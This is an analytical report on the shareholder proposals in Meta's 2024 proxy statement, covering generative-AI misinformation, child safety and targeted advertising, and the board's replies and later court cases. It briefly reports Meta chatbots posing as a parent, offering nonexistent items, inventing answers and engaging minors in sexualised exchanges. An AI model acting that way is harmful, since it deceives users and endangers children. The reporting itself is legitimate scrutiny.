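# Meta's 2024 proxy statement and the shareholder proposals on generative AI, child safety and targeted advertising

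## What the proxy statement was and how a shareholder proposal works

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, held its 2024 annual meeting of shareholders online on 29 May. On or about 19 April, it sent out its proxy statement, the document in which a US listed company sets out the items shareholders will vote on and the board's recommendation on each. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2024) had fourteen items. Management proposed four: the election of ten directors, the choice of auditor, a limit on officers' legal liability and a change to the employee share plan. Shareholders proposed the other ten. The board recommended voting against all ten, and they all failed.

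One of the ten proposals asked for a report on misinformation and generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request). Another asked for child safety targets, and a third for a study of how the AI behind targeted advertising affects human rights. Meta would not have been obliged to act on any of them even if a majority had voted in favor, and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, had enough votes to defeat them by himself.

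### What a proxy statement is for

A proxy is the authority to vote someone else's shares. Big companies came to depend on proxies in the late nineteenth century, when their shareholders lived too far apart to meet in person. *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes how managers then used the system to keep their positions. They mailed shareholders cards that gave management sweeping authority, sometimes for several years, and sometimes did not tell them everything that would come up at the meeting.

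Congress responded in 1934 with a law that lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, set rules for anyone who asks shareholders for their proxies. Under those rules, a company may not send shareholders a proxy card unless a proxy statement comes with it or before it.

Most shareholders vote by proxy, so a proposal has almost no chance of passing if it is raised only at the meeting and isn't on the proxy card. In 1942 the SEC began requiring companies to print shareholders' proposals in their own proxy materials. The current version of that requirement is Rule 14a-8.

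### How a proposal gets in

Under the SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one to submit a proposal. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold. Each may submit only one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including the supporting argument, and must offer the company times to discuss it between 10 and 30 days after submission. Someone must also present the proposal at the meeting. If the proponent fails to appear without good cause, the company may exclude all of that proponent's proposals for the next two calendar years.

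Several shareholders can co-file a proposal, and they may choose a lead filer to deal with the company. An investment firm or campaign group can also file on a shareholder's behalf, as several did at Meta in 2024.

A company can try to exclude a proposal it does not want to print, but it must show that one of the rule's thirteen substantive grounds applies. For example, it may leave out a proposal that deals with its "ordinary business operations" or one that it has already substantially implemented. Shareholders can resubmit a losing proposal the next year, but the company may leave it out if support was too low: under 5% of the votes cast if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, under 15% if twice, and under 25% if three times or more.

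A company that wants to leave out a shareholder proposal has to file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement. For Meta in 2024, the deadline was about 30 January. In practice the company also asks SEC staff for a "no-action letter", which states that the staff will not recommend enforcement if the company omits the proposal. These letters are not binding, but the Congressional Research Service says they play a key practical role in deciding which proposals reach a vote. Few companies would want to omit a proposal after the staff had declined to back them.

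If the proxy statement includes the proposal, the company may also print its argument against it. The rule sets no word limit for that reply, and some of the Meta board's replies in 2024 fill about two pages. The proponent gets to see the reply at least 30 days before the company files the statement and can complain to SEC staff about anything materially false or misleading in it. Meta printed the proposals as it received them and disclaimed responsibility for their contents.

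### Why a majority would not have bound the board

Meta is a Delaware corporation, and state corporate law gives a company's board the power to manage it. The SEC has long held that a shareholder proposal that tries to order the company to act is generally improper under state law, except for some bylaw amendments. Proponents therefore word their proposals as requests. A note in Rule 14a-8 encourages this, because SEC staff assume that a proposal worded as a recommendation is proper unless the company shows otherwise. Lawyers call these proposals "precatory", and they make up the overwhelming majority of shareholder proposals.

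Eight of the ten proposals at Meta used the word "request". Proposal 10, on targeted advertising, had shareholders "direct" the board to publish an assessment, and Proposal 9 was a resolution to add a sentence to the company's governance guidelines. The firmer wording probably made no legal difference, since neither proposal was a bylaw amendment. A board that loses such a vote can still do nothing, but it faces the embarrassment of ignoring its shareholders and may lose their votes at the next election of directors.

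Critics of the system as it stood in 2024 argue that many proposals take up management's time to push social and political causes, while supporters credit it with useful corporate governance reforms. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, sided largely with the critics. He expressed "high confidence" that staff would let companies exclude precatory (non-binding) proposals as improper under Delaware law if a lawyer's opinion supported the request. On that reading, a company in Meta's position could exclude most of the shareholder proposals on a ballot like this one.

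### The voting rule and the two classes of shares

Meta has two classes of stock. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. On 1 April 2024, the date used to determine who could vote, there were 2,191,141,974 Class A shares and 345,392,201 Class B shares. Zuckerberg held nearly all the Class B shares, which made up 13.6% of the stock and carried 61.2% of the votes.

The two classes vote together. A shareholder proposal passes if more than half of the votes cast "for" or "against" it are "for". Abstentions and broker non-votes are left out of this calculation, but they do count towards the quorum, the minimum share of voting power that has to take part for the meeting to do business. A broker non-vote arises when a broker holds shares for a client who has sent no instructions. Without instructions, the broker may vote only on routine matters, and the only routine matter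 on the 2024 ballot was the choice of auditor.

If a shareholder signs and returns the proxy card but marks no choice on an item, the vote follows the board's recommendation. The board recommended voting against all ten shareholder proposals, so a signed blank card counted as a vote against each of them.

Meta is listed on Nasdaq, which defines a "controlled company" as one in which a single holder or group has more than half the voting power for electing directors. Meta meets this definition because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the voting power. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its requirements to have a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee, and an independent process for nominating directors.

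Meta follows all three anyway. In 2024 its board classed nine of the ten nominees as independent, all except Zuckerberg, and only independent directors sit on the committee that handles pay, nominations and governance. Meta presents this as its own choice, and Nasdaq's rules would let the company reverse it. But the committee's members also have to meet independence requirements in Meta's consent order with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so Meta probably has less freedom to change this than Nasdaq's rules alone would allow.

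### The ten proposals

| No. | Subject | Lead or sole filer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One vote for every share | NorthStar Asset Management, Inc. Funded Pension Plan |
| 6 | Report on misinformation and disinformation from generative AI | Arjuna Capital, for John B. Alexander |
| 7 | Voting results broken down by share class | Treasurer for the State of Illinois |
| 8 | Report on human rights risks in the five largest non-US markets | AkademikerPension, for Kapitalforeningen MP Invest |
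| 9 | Power for the lead independent director to add items to the board's agenda | SHARE, for the Pension Fund of the United Church of Canada |
| 10 | Human rights impact assessment of the AI behind targeted advertising | Mercy Investment Services, Inc. |
| 11 | Child safety targets and an annual report | Proxy Impact, for two family trusts |
| 12 | Report and advisory vote on a higher minimum age for users | National Legal and Policy Center |
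| 13 | Report on political advertising and election measures | As You Sow, for Thomas Van Dyck |
| 14 | Report on whether lobbying fits the company's climate goals | The Presbyterian Church (USA) |

Only Proposal 6 concerns generative AI. Proposal 10 is about an older kind of AI, the systems that decide which ads a given user sees. Proposal 11 is about child safety, whatever technology is involved. Proposals 8 and 13 overlap with Proposal 6 because they also deal with false information on Meta's platforms, whether or not AI produced it.

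The board gave one list of factors that it takes into account in answering all ten:

- its talks with the proponents
- the preferences that shareholders have expressed
- the company's current practices
- whether, in the directors' judgment, the proposal is in the company's best interests
- the cost, feasibility and risks of doing what the proposal asks
- earlier shareholder support for related topics
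- what peers and the wider market do

Meta did not disclose how the board weighed these against one another, but the board's printed responses rely heavily on current practices. In nine of the ten, the board called the request "unnecessary", usually arguing that Meta was already doing enough. The exception was Proposal 12, on the minimum age, where the main objection was cost. It is easier to argue that a proposal is unnecessary to shareholders than to the SEC. To exclude a proposal as substantially implemented, a company must persuade SEC staff that it has already done essentially what the proposal asks, whereas in a proxy statement it need only argue that its existing work is good enough.

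### The first AI proposals at large technology companies

Proposals about AI were new in the 2024 season. ChatGPT became famous in late 2022, too late for shareholder advocates to file AI proposals for the 2023 meetings, as Governance Intelligence (2024) pointed out. By January 2024, at least half a dozen companies had reportedly received a proposal on AI transparency, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Corp Fin Doesn’t Grant No-Action Relief for “AI Transparency” Proposals*.

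Microsoft was the first company whose shareholders voted on a misinformation proposal from Arjuna Capital, the investment firm behind Proposal 6 at Meta. Arjuna Capital (2023) asked Microsoft's board for a report in nearly the same words it later used at Meta. Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and former Nirvana bassist, presented the proposal at the meeting on 7 December 2023. Microsoft's *Current Report* of the following day recorded 1,075,050,578 votes for and 4,003,579,250 against, or 21.2% in favour.

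Apple's case mattered more for the procedure. A fund of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labour unions, asked Apple for a report on its use of AI in its business and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple wanted to leave the proposal out of its proxy statement, arguing mainly that it dealt with ordinary business. In a letter of 3 January 2024, staff at the SEC (2024) disagreed. They found that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" and did not try to micromanage the company, ESG Dive reported. They gave Disney the same answer about a similar proposal. The AFL-CIO then had AI proposals pending at four other technology companies, according to The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024).

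The Fortune article *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) described this as a ruling that companies like Apple could not bar shareholders from voting on such matters. That is a little too broad, since each letter dealt with one proposal and was not binding. The letters were still a strong hint to other companies, and they came almost four weeks before Meta's deadline for seeking an exclusion.

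Apple's shareholders voted in February. Apple counted 3,333,209,334 votes for the proposal and 5,549,219,868 against, or 37.5% in favour. (With abstentions in the total, the figure would be 36.5%.)

Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the last of the four, with its shareholders due to vote on Arjuna's misinformation proposal on 7 June 2024, nine days after Meta's meeting. Alphabet's board also recommended a vote against the proposal, arguing that the company's existing risk frameworks, product policies and tools already gave it a foundation for dealing with the problem.

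The week after Meta's meeting, Open MIC, a campaign group and co-filer at Meta, issued a press release titled *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. It described similar resolutions as having "progressively earned support" at Microsoft and then Apple. Support did rise from 21% at Microsoft to 37.5% at Apple, but the two proposals asked for different things. The Apple proposal, from a union fund, focused on risks to workers and asked for a fairly mild disclosure. Arjuna wanted Microsoft to assess the harm that its own products might do to the public. Some investors could easily have supported the Apple request and balked at the Microsoft one, so the rise is weak evidence that shareholders were growing more worried about AI.

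## The proposal on generative AI misinformation and the board's answer

Arjuna Capital filed Proposal 6 for John B. Alexander, with three co-filers: the Marguerite Casey Foundation and the Woodcock Foundation, both represented by Open MIC, and an individual, Mary Hawkins. Open MIC's *Shareholders Prepare to Vote on Handling of Generative AI by Meta* (2024) also lists Ekō, an international group that campaigns on corporate accountability, as a co-filer, but the proxy statement doesn't mention the group. Hawkins probably filed through Ekō. Christina O'Connell, who runs Ekō's work with shareholders, told Justin Hendrix in *The Role of Shareholder Activism in Tech Accountability* (2024) that the group organises its members' participation in shareholder proposals, and the proxy statement names her as the representative of another individual co-filer on Proposal 8.

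The proponents wanted a report within a year of the meeting, with annual updates. It would assess the risks that generative AI poses to Meta's business and the public through misinformation and disinformation (false information spread to deceive), and explain how Meta plans to address the harm and measure whether its efforts work. Meta could leave out trade secrets and legally privileged material. The proponents and the board disagreed mostly about the request for measurement, because Meta had already published a good deal about its policies.

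The request covers false content that Meta's own AI tools produce, such as an invented answer from a chatbot, and false content that people make with any company's tools and post on Facebook or Instagram. The proponents quoted Meta's warning that its own tools could "generate fictional responses". On users' posts, they cited Meta's record before generative AI: the Russian disinformation campaign of 2016, the false stories that preceded the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and posts questioning Brazil's election in 2022.

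### Section 230 and content from Meta's own tools

The distinction between Meta's tools and users' posts matters legally. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user defames someone in a post, the victim can sue the user but generally can't sue Meta.

The proposal stated that legal experts think this protection is unlikely to extend to content from Meta's own technology. The argument depends on who "provided" the information, which under the statute includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. If a Meta chatbot generates a false criminal accusation against a real person, the victim can argue that Meta provided it because Meta's software produced the words. Meta could reply that the content came from the user's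 prompt. That reply is more convincing for an image that a user described in detail than for a false answer to a plain question.

Section 230, enacted in 1996, doesn't mention generative AI, so whether it covers AI output depends on how courts read it. The proponents named no experts and gave no source for their view, and they probably overstated the legal risk. Even without Section 230 protection, Meta would be liable only if a plaintiff had a valid legal claim, such as defamation, and much political misinformation is lawful in the United States.

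The board's reply did not mention Section 230.

### Principles, oversight and fact-checkers

Meta's board began its reply with the "five pillars of Responsible AI" that the company published in 2021: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. The board wrote that a team drawn from several disciplines supports this work, and that the directors oversee AI risks, including misinformation, directly and through committees. It didn't name the committees, give an example of a risk they had examined, or respond to the proponents' point that Meta had split up its responsible AI team in November 2023.

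Arjuna wrote to Meta's shareholders on 23 April, a few days after the proxy statement went out, arguing that the proposal asked for more than a description of principles. This is hard to dispute, since an investor can know that one of the pillars is "Robustness & Safety" without knowing how often Meta's chatbot makes things up.

The board did not explain how Meta checks what its chatbots write. Arjuna gave recent examples of why that might matter. Meta had just added AI assistants to its apps, and one had posed as a mother in a private Facebook group, while another had offered to give away items that did not exist. Arjuna also cited a test in which Llama 2, an earlier Meta language model, gave invented answers 48% of the time, but Meta had by then released its successor, Llama 3. Some of Arjuna's other examples were less relevant, such as fake nude images of Taylor Swift, which do serious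 harm but not mainly by misleading people.

The board made a stronger case on fact-checking. Meta had more than 90 independent partners who reviewed and rated viral misinformation in more than 60 languages. They could check AI-generated content like any other, and Meta labelled what they debunked. The board argued that the priority should be catching harmful content, whether or not AI made it.

That principle is sensible if the system can cope with the volume. Arjuna worried that generative AI makes believable falsehoods far easier to produce. Fact-checkers who review claims one at a time could then fall behind, even if they spot AI fakes as well as any other kind.

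Finally, the board said that Meta already provides "significant levels of transparency" and listed several publications:

- quarterly Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which the board cited for their information on fake accounts
- quarterly updates from the Oversight Board, the body that Meta set up to review its content decisions
- quarterly lists of the most-viewed domains, links, pages and posts in Facebook's US feed
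- "system cards" that explain how the AI in features such as search works

Arjuna's best point was that the enforcement reports, which track how Meta applies various content rules, don't measure misinformation. The Oversight Board had recommended that Meta publish quarterly enforcement data on misinformation, but Meta had not done so, saying the work was complex and needed substantial resources. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim by Meta's board that a further report was unnecessary. The most-viewed lists don't fill the gap, because they show what was popular, not what was false, and they leave out India and Mexico, two of the countries whose elections worried the proponents.

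### How Meta marks and detects AI images

The board put a lot of weight on labelling. Meta was using or developing three technical methods for recognising AI images.

The simplest way to identify an AI-made image is by its metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as a note of which program made it. Any platform can read metadata, but it's easily lost, since a screenshot of the image won't include it. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels that is too faint for people to see but that the right software can detect. It is harder to lose by accident, though someone determined may manage to remove it. Metadata and watermarks only help if the AI tool's maker has added them. A classifier works without them because it is a model trained on real and AI-made images to estimate which kind a new image is, but it can miss fakes and flag genuine photographs.

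In April 2024 Meta had only part of this in place. It put visible markers, watermarks and metadata on photorealistic images from its own Meta AI feature. It was still building software to read the signals in images from other companies' tools, and expected to start labelling those images "in the coming months". It was adding a way for users to disclose realistic AI video and audio, and might penalise those who didn't. It was also still working on classifiers. Its researchers had developed Stable Signature, which builds the watermark into the image generator and could be useful for open-source models, where users might otherwise switch watermarking off.

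Arjuna objected that these tools were unfinished and that, given Meta's record, shareholders needed a way to know whether they worked. As You Sow's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2024), written in support of Proposal 13, quotes Meta's own admission that "it's not yet possible to identify all AI-generated content" and that people can strip out invisible markers. Labelling of this kind works best when people aren't trying to deceive anyone, because a propagandist can choose a tool that adds no markers.

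### Political advertisements and Proposal 13

A separate Meta rule, in effect since January 2024, required advertisers to disclose certain uses of AI or other digital techniques in ads about politics, elections or social issues. The rule covered photorealistic images, video and realistic audio that depicted a real person saying or doing something they didn't, a realistic person who doesn't exist, or a realistic event that never happened. It also covered altered footage of real events.

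The board repeated this rule in its answer to Proposal 13, filed by As You Sow. The proposal asked Meta to report on the pros and cons of banning all political advertising and of restoring the "enhanced actions" it took around the 2020 US election, when it changed the news feed to favour mainstream news over partisan pages. The board added that Meta rejects an ad if it finds that the advertiser failed to disclose, and may penalise repeat offenders. It also cited about 40,000 people working on safety and security, and a ban on new political ads in the last week of the US campaign. It did not discuss the 2020 changes to the feed.

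### The test in India

While shareholders were deciding how to vote, Ekō and a partner group, India Civil Watch International, tested Meta's ad review during India's seven-phase general election. They set up new Facebook accounts outside India and submitted 22 ads in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. They aimed the ads at districts about to enter the 48-hour "silence period" before voting, when Indian rules forbid election advertising. Some ads called for Muslims to be burned, and one called for the execution of an opposition politician. Each ad had an image made with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Dall-E, none of which Meta makes.

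Meta approved 14 of the 22 ads within 24 hours, according to Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads* (2024). It rejected five for hate speech or incitement to violence, and three because they might be political ads, which only authorised accounts may run. None of the approved ads carried an AI label. When the researchers changed a few words or swapped the image in a rejected ad, Meta approved the new versions in less than 12 hours. The researchers withdrew every ad before any user could see it.

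The test is good evidence that Meta's checks before publication could miss open calls for violence, in its largest market and during an election. It is weaker evidence about generative AI, because the worst material was in the text, which Meta's rules would have banned with or without an image. The researchers did not submit the same ads with ordinary photographs, so the test cannot show whether the AI images made any difference. The missing labels are more relevant, although Meta had not promised to catch all content made with other companies' tools, and its rule for political ads relied on advertisers to disclose AI use. The test did not cover what Meta's own AI tools produce.

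The result of 14 out of 22 is not an estimate of how much hateful advertising gets past Meta in general. The sample was small, Ekō designed the ads to probe for weaknesses, and it doesn't make clear whether the 22 include the reworded versions.

Meta replied to Ekō in writing, asking for details of any content that might break its rules. It repeated that advertisers must get authorisation for political ads and that it removes violating content however it was made. A spokesperson told the press that Meta reviews ads before and after they go live, and that it could not comment on the claims because the authors had deleted the ads immediately, Storyboard18 reported. Later review might have caught some of the ads once they were running, but people could have seen them in the meantime, and it does not explain why Meta approved them.

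Ekō had an interest in the result. On 23 May, six days before the vote, *A message to META investors* (2024) used the test to urge shareholders to support Proposal 6 and stressed the 2024 elections. Yet Meta would have had until May 2025 to publish the requested report, which would certainly have been too late for India's election and might well have been for the US election in November.

### What happened afterwards

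The 2024 elections turned out better than the proponents had feared. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reviewed them that December in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024). Axios reported in *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) that, during the main election periods, AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation Meta's fact-checkers rated. Meta had caught several covert attempts to spread election disinformation with deepfakes, but Clegg judged the overall impact "modest and limited in scope". Arjuna had criticised him in April for playing down the threat, but on this evidence he was closer to the truth than Arjuna, at least for that year.

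The figure is a share of the items that fact-checkers rated, so it does not measure how many people saw each one, and it counts only the AI content that the fact-checkers recognised. Still, they concentrated on viral misinformation, and a large number of successful AI fakes would probably have raised the share well above 1%.

Meta also reported that its own image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before the US election, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. The safeguard was therefore used on a large scale, but many of those requests may have been harmless jokes, and a count of refusals doesn't measure how many similar requests succeeded.

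The proponents had asked for numbers like these, and Meta was evidently able to produce them. But the numbers covered one year's elections, and the proposal asked for an annual assessment that included the risks to the company and the planned remedies. Microsoft came closer with a long report on responsible AI, published after the vote on its own version of the proposal. Natasha Lamb, Arjuna's chief investment officer, told Hendrix that it was the best reporting so far, with some metrics, but that Microsoft was "not quite there". She said the proposal had helped bring about the report, although as the proposal's sponsor she is not a neutral judge.

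The board had cited Meta's fact-checking programme in its argument, but in January 2025, less than nine months after the proxy statement, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Meta said that expert fact-checkers had their own biases and had checked too much content, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025). It replaced the programme with Community Notes, which lets users write and rate notes that add context to posts. Meta began testing Community Notes that March and soon after stopped new fact-checks in the US, but kept its fact-checking partners in other countries for the time being, according to TechYes' *Meta fact checking program ending*.

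Meta had based its reassuring figure for 2024 on those fact-checkers' ratings, so without them it could not calculate the same figure for a later US election. Under Proposal 6, Meta could still have dropped the programme, but it would have had to explain in the requested report how it planned to measure misinformation afterwards.

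## The proposals on child safety and targeted advertising and the board's answers

Proposal 11 also asked Meta for measurements, in this case of harm to children. Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy firm, filed it for two family trusts, the Lisette Cooper 2015 Trust and the Linda C. Wisnewski Trust. Most of the seven co-filers were religious bodies or Catholic health-care systems, including the Maryknoll Sisters, the Adrian Dominican Sisters and CommonSpirit Health.

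The proponents wanted the board to adopt targets within a year and to publish an annual report with "quantitative metrics" on whether Meta was reducing actual harm to children worldwide. Meta could choose the metrics. The proponents complained that Meta's website listed many safety measures but no company-wide targets that would let investors judge whether the measures worked.

### The proponents' evidence

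The proponents cited Meta's own research on how Instagram affects teenagers' self-image, and a Wall Street Journal investigation into how Instagram's algorithms guided paedophiles to sellers of abuse material. They also cited a fine of over $400 million in 2022 for failing to protect children's data on Instagram. Some of their evidence was weaker, such as a British ranking that put Instagram first for cyberbullying, which they took from a website that compiles statistics.

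They wrote that Meta's platforms accounted for over 27 million (85%) of the nearly 32 million cases of child sexual abuse material reported in 2022. These reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for them.

Companies find much of this material by searching for it, so the number of reports they make depends on their size and how hard they search. Meta's 85% share of reports therefore does not mean that 85% of online abuse happens on its platforms. Many reports also concern copies of the same files. Proposal 12 quoted a finding that six videos made up more than half of the material reported on Facebook and Instagram. It also gave Meta's share as roughly 95% of 29 million reports. Both versions imply about 27 million reports from Meta, so they differ mainly in the total.

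The proponents also objected that Meta had started encrypting Messenger, which child protection groups warned would hide millions of reports. If the groups were right, Meta's count of reports would fall even though children were no safer.

A high number of reports isn't necessarily a sign of good work either. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the commander of the state's internet crimes unit testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% required a warrant before officers could open them because nobody at Meta had looked at them, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

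### The board's numbers

Meta's board listed many measures in reply, including more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families, some of which let parents set time limits. In January 2024 the company announced that it was hiding more content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers. It was also moving existing teen accounts to its most restrictive content setting, which it had previously applied only to new ones.

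Meta monitored more than 60 signs of suspicious behaviour to identify predators, and automatically disabled accounts that showed enough of these signs. It removed over 90,000 accounts this way between August and December 2023. In August, it also disabled more than 500,000 accounts for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The amount of exploitation content it acted on rose by 135% in the third quarter of 2023.

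These numbers show that Meta was taking action, but not whether children were safer. The amount of content a platform acts on depends on how much abuse there is and what share of it the platform catches. Suppose a platform catches 400 of 1,000 abusive posts in one quarter and 640 of 800 in the next. The count rises by 60%, even though there is less abuse and the number of missed posts falls from 600 to 160. But the count would also be 640 if abuse had grown to 1,600 posts and the platform still caught 40%.

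The board linked the 135% rise to better detection and to investigators who broke up predatory networks. If that is right, as it may well be, the figure measures Meta's effort.

A better measure would estimate the total, including what Meta misses. Meta already published one in the same proxy statement, reporting that hate speech had fallen from an estimated 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook in late 2020 to 0.01–0.02% in late 2023. The board gave no such figure for child exploitation. Sampling would work less well for grooming, which often happens in private messages, but Meta could survey teenagers regularly about how often strangers approach them for sex.

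The board also pointed to its quarterly enforcement reports, as it did in its answer on generative AI. In 2026 the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that these reports did not adequately inform the public about the risks to young users. The judge relied partly on an expert, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports measure how well Meta detects problems, not how common the problems are. The proponents had made essentially the same argument in 2024.

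### Proposal 12 and a higher minimum age

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, cited many of the same harms in Proposal 12 but asked for an outside report on the risks and benefits of raising the minimum age, which was 13 for Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Shareholders would then hold an advisory vote on whether to raise it. Zuckerberg could have decided that vote with his own shares.

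A higher minimum age might reduce harm, and the metrics in Proposal 11 would have helped investors judge that policy or any other.

The board reused much of its reply to Proposal 11 and added that the report and vote would impose "substantial burdens and costs". It gave no estimate, and one report and one more ballot item seem unlikely to seriously burden a company with revenue of $134.9 billion in 2023.

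The board's argument about enforcement was better. Children lie about their age, and a higher age limit does little good if Meta can't tell who is below it. The board called age verification an industry-wide problem and supported a federal law that would require app stores to get parents' approval before anyone under 16 downloads an app. The law would also shift much of the work from Meta to Apple and Google.

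### New Mexico's lawsuit

Both proposals presented lawsuits by US states as a risk to the company. Proposal 11 mentioned 42 states, and Proposal 12 mentioned 41 states and the District of Columbia, the same total. According to Alexander's *NJ AG Platkin, 41 Other Attorneys General Sue Meta*, New Jersey and 32 other states sued together in federal court, and the rest sued separately. Proposal 12 also cited a suit that New Mexico's attorney general filed in December 2023.

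New Mexico's case went to trial in February 2026. Jurors considered whether specific safety statements by Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and another executive had misled users, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Meta's lawyers argued that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful content, but admitted that some gets through, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). In March the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

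In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people. That brought the total to nearly $942 million. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*.

Some of the internal documents in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's ruling are hard to reconcile with the board's confidence. According to one from June 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. That was almost five years before the proxy statement, and the judge found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the case. But investors who read only the board's reply would not have learned that Meta's recommendation systems had contributed to the problem.

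The evidence on mental health is more contested. The judge accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern that they would not have without social media. The estimate covers all social media, and the judge acknowledged that American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm, but the judge thought these experts had looked at too little of the evidence.

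He ordered Meta to keep teenagers' accounts private by default, stop adults from messaging teenagers they aren't connected to, and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. But he did not restrict infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithms, largely because he thought doing so would conflict with free-speech protections and Section 230.

He also rejected most of the state's demands on age checks. A federal privacy law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and strict checks on Meta alone would probably send users to other platforms. He largely agreed with Meta's board that the problem needs an industry-wide solution.

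The ruling also requires Meta to report the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material and to improve that rate by at least 5% over the five years of the order. This numerical target is closer to what Proposal 11 requested than anything the board offered in 2024. It is still a target for detection, though, and the judge did not specify how Meta should estimate the material it fails to find. The five-year period does not run during appeals if Meta posts a bond, so the results may take a long time to arrive.

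### The multistate settlement

The joint federal case took longer. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' claims before trial. She also ruled that, if the children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met its requirements to notify parents and get their consent, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in August as the first of 29 states, wrote Bansal (2026) in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*.

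On 26 August, shortly after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, ending claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement with the 29 states in her court the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

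Meta may end up paying less. CyberInsider reported that $12.1 billion is guaranteed. The rest depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*.

The settlement shows that the proponents were right about the financial risk, but it does not establish that the states' allegations were true, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The guaranteed amount alone is about 9% of Meta's 2023 revenue, although Meta will pay it over ten years. Individuals and school districts can still sue, and Florida refused to join the settlement. Its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts" and said the state would go to trial, Orlando Weekly reported.

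The settlement also gives the states some of what Proposal 11 was meant to give shareholders. An independent auditor will assess how Meta implements its safety features and how effective they are, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta must also respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content, a measurable standard that doesn't ensure the responses are useful.

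### Chatbots and minors

The board did not mention chatbots in its reply to Proposal 11, although Meta was adding AI assistants to its apps that month. The measures against exploitation in the reply were mostly ways to find and remove human predators, which are of little use when a teenager is having a sexual conversation with one of Meta's own chatbots.

Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, testified in the New Mexico case about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions. Meta responded that people were not using the chatbots as intended. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court rejected this argument because Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get around its safety tools. The judge called such misuse "reasonably expected". He ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised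 interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor.

He made no finding on how often these conversations happened, or whether they were already a problem in April 2024. The ruling therefore doesn't prove that the board's assurances were false at the time, but it does suggest they left out a foreseeable risk.

### How a neutral advertisement can reach a skewed audience

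Proposal 10, on the AI behind targeted advertising, came from Mercy Investment Services, the investment arm of a Catholic order, and NEI Investments, a Canadian fund manager. They wanted Meta to publish an independent assessment by 1 June 2025. NEI Investments (2022) published a nearly identical proposal for the previous year's meeting, but that one asked about targeted advertising without singling out AI.

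Meta had tried to exclude an earlier version of the proposal, pointing out that the SEC had let Disney omit one about advertising on social media. The proponents answered that Disney was just one advertiser among many, while Meta got about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Meta shareholders push for better governance of human rights risks*. The SEC sided with the proponents.

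In 2024 the proponents cited privacy penalties of $5 billion in the United States and $1.3 billion in the European Union. They also argued that Meta could do a global study fairly easily, since EU law already required it to collect and report data on its systems. Both points have some merit, but they have little bearing on discrimination, the other main harm in the proposal.

Discrimination can arise even if an advertiser treats everyone alike. The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software then selects which of those people see it. Whenever someone's feed has space for an ad, the eligible ads compete in an automated auction. The outcome depends on how much each advertiser will pay and on the software's estimate of how likely that person is to respond.

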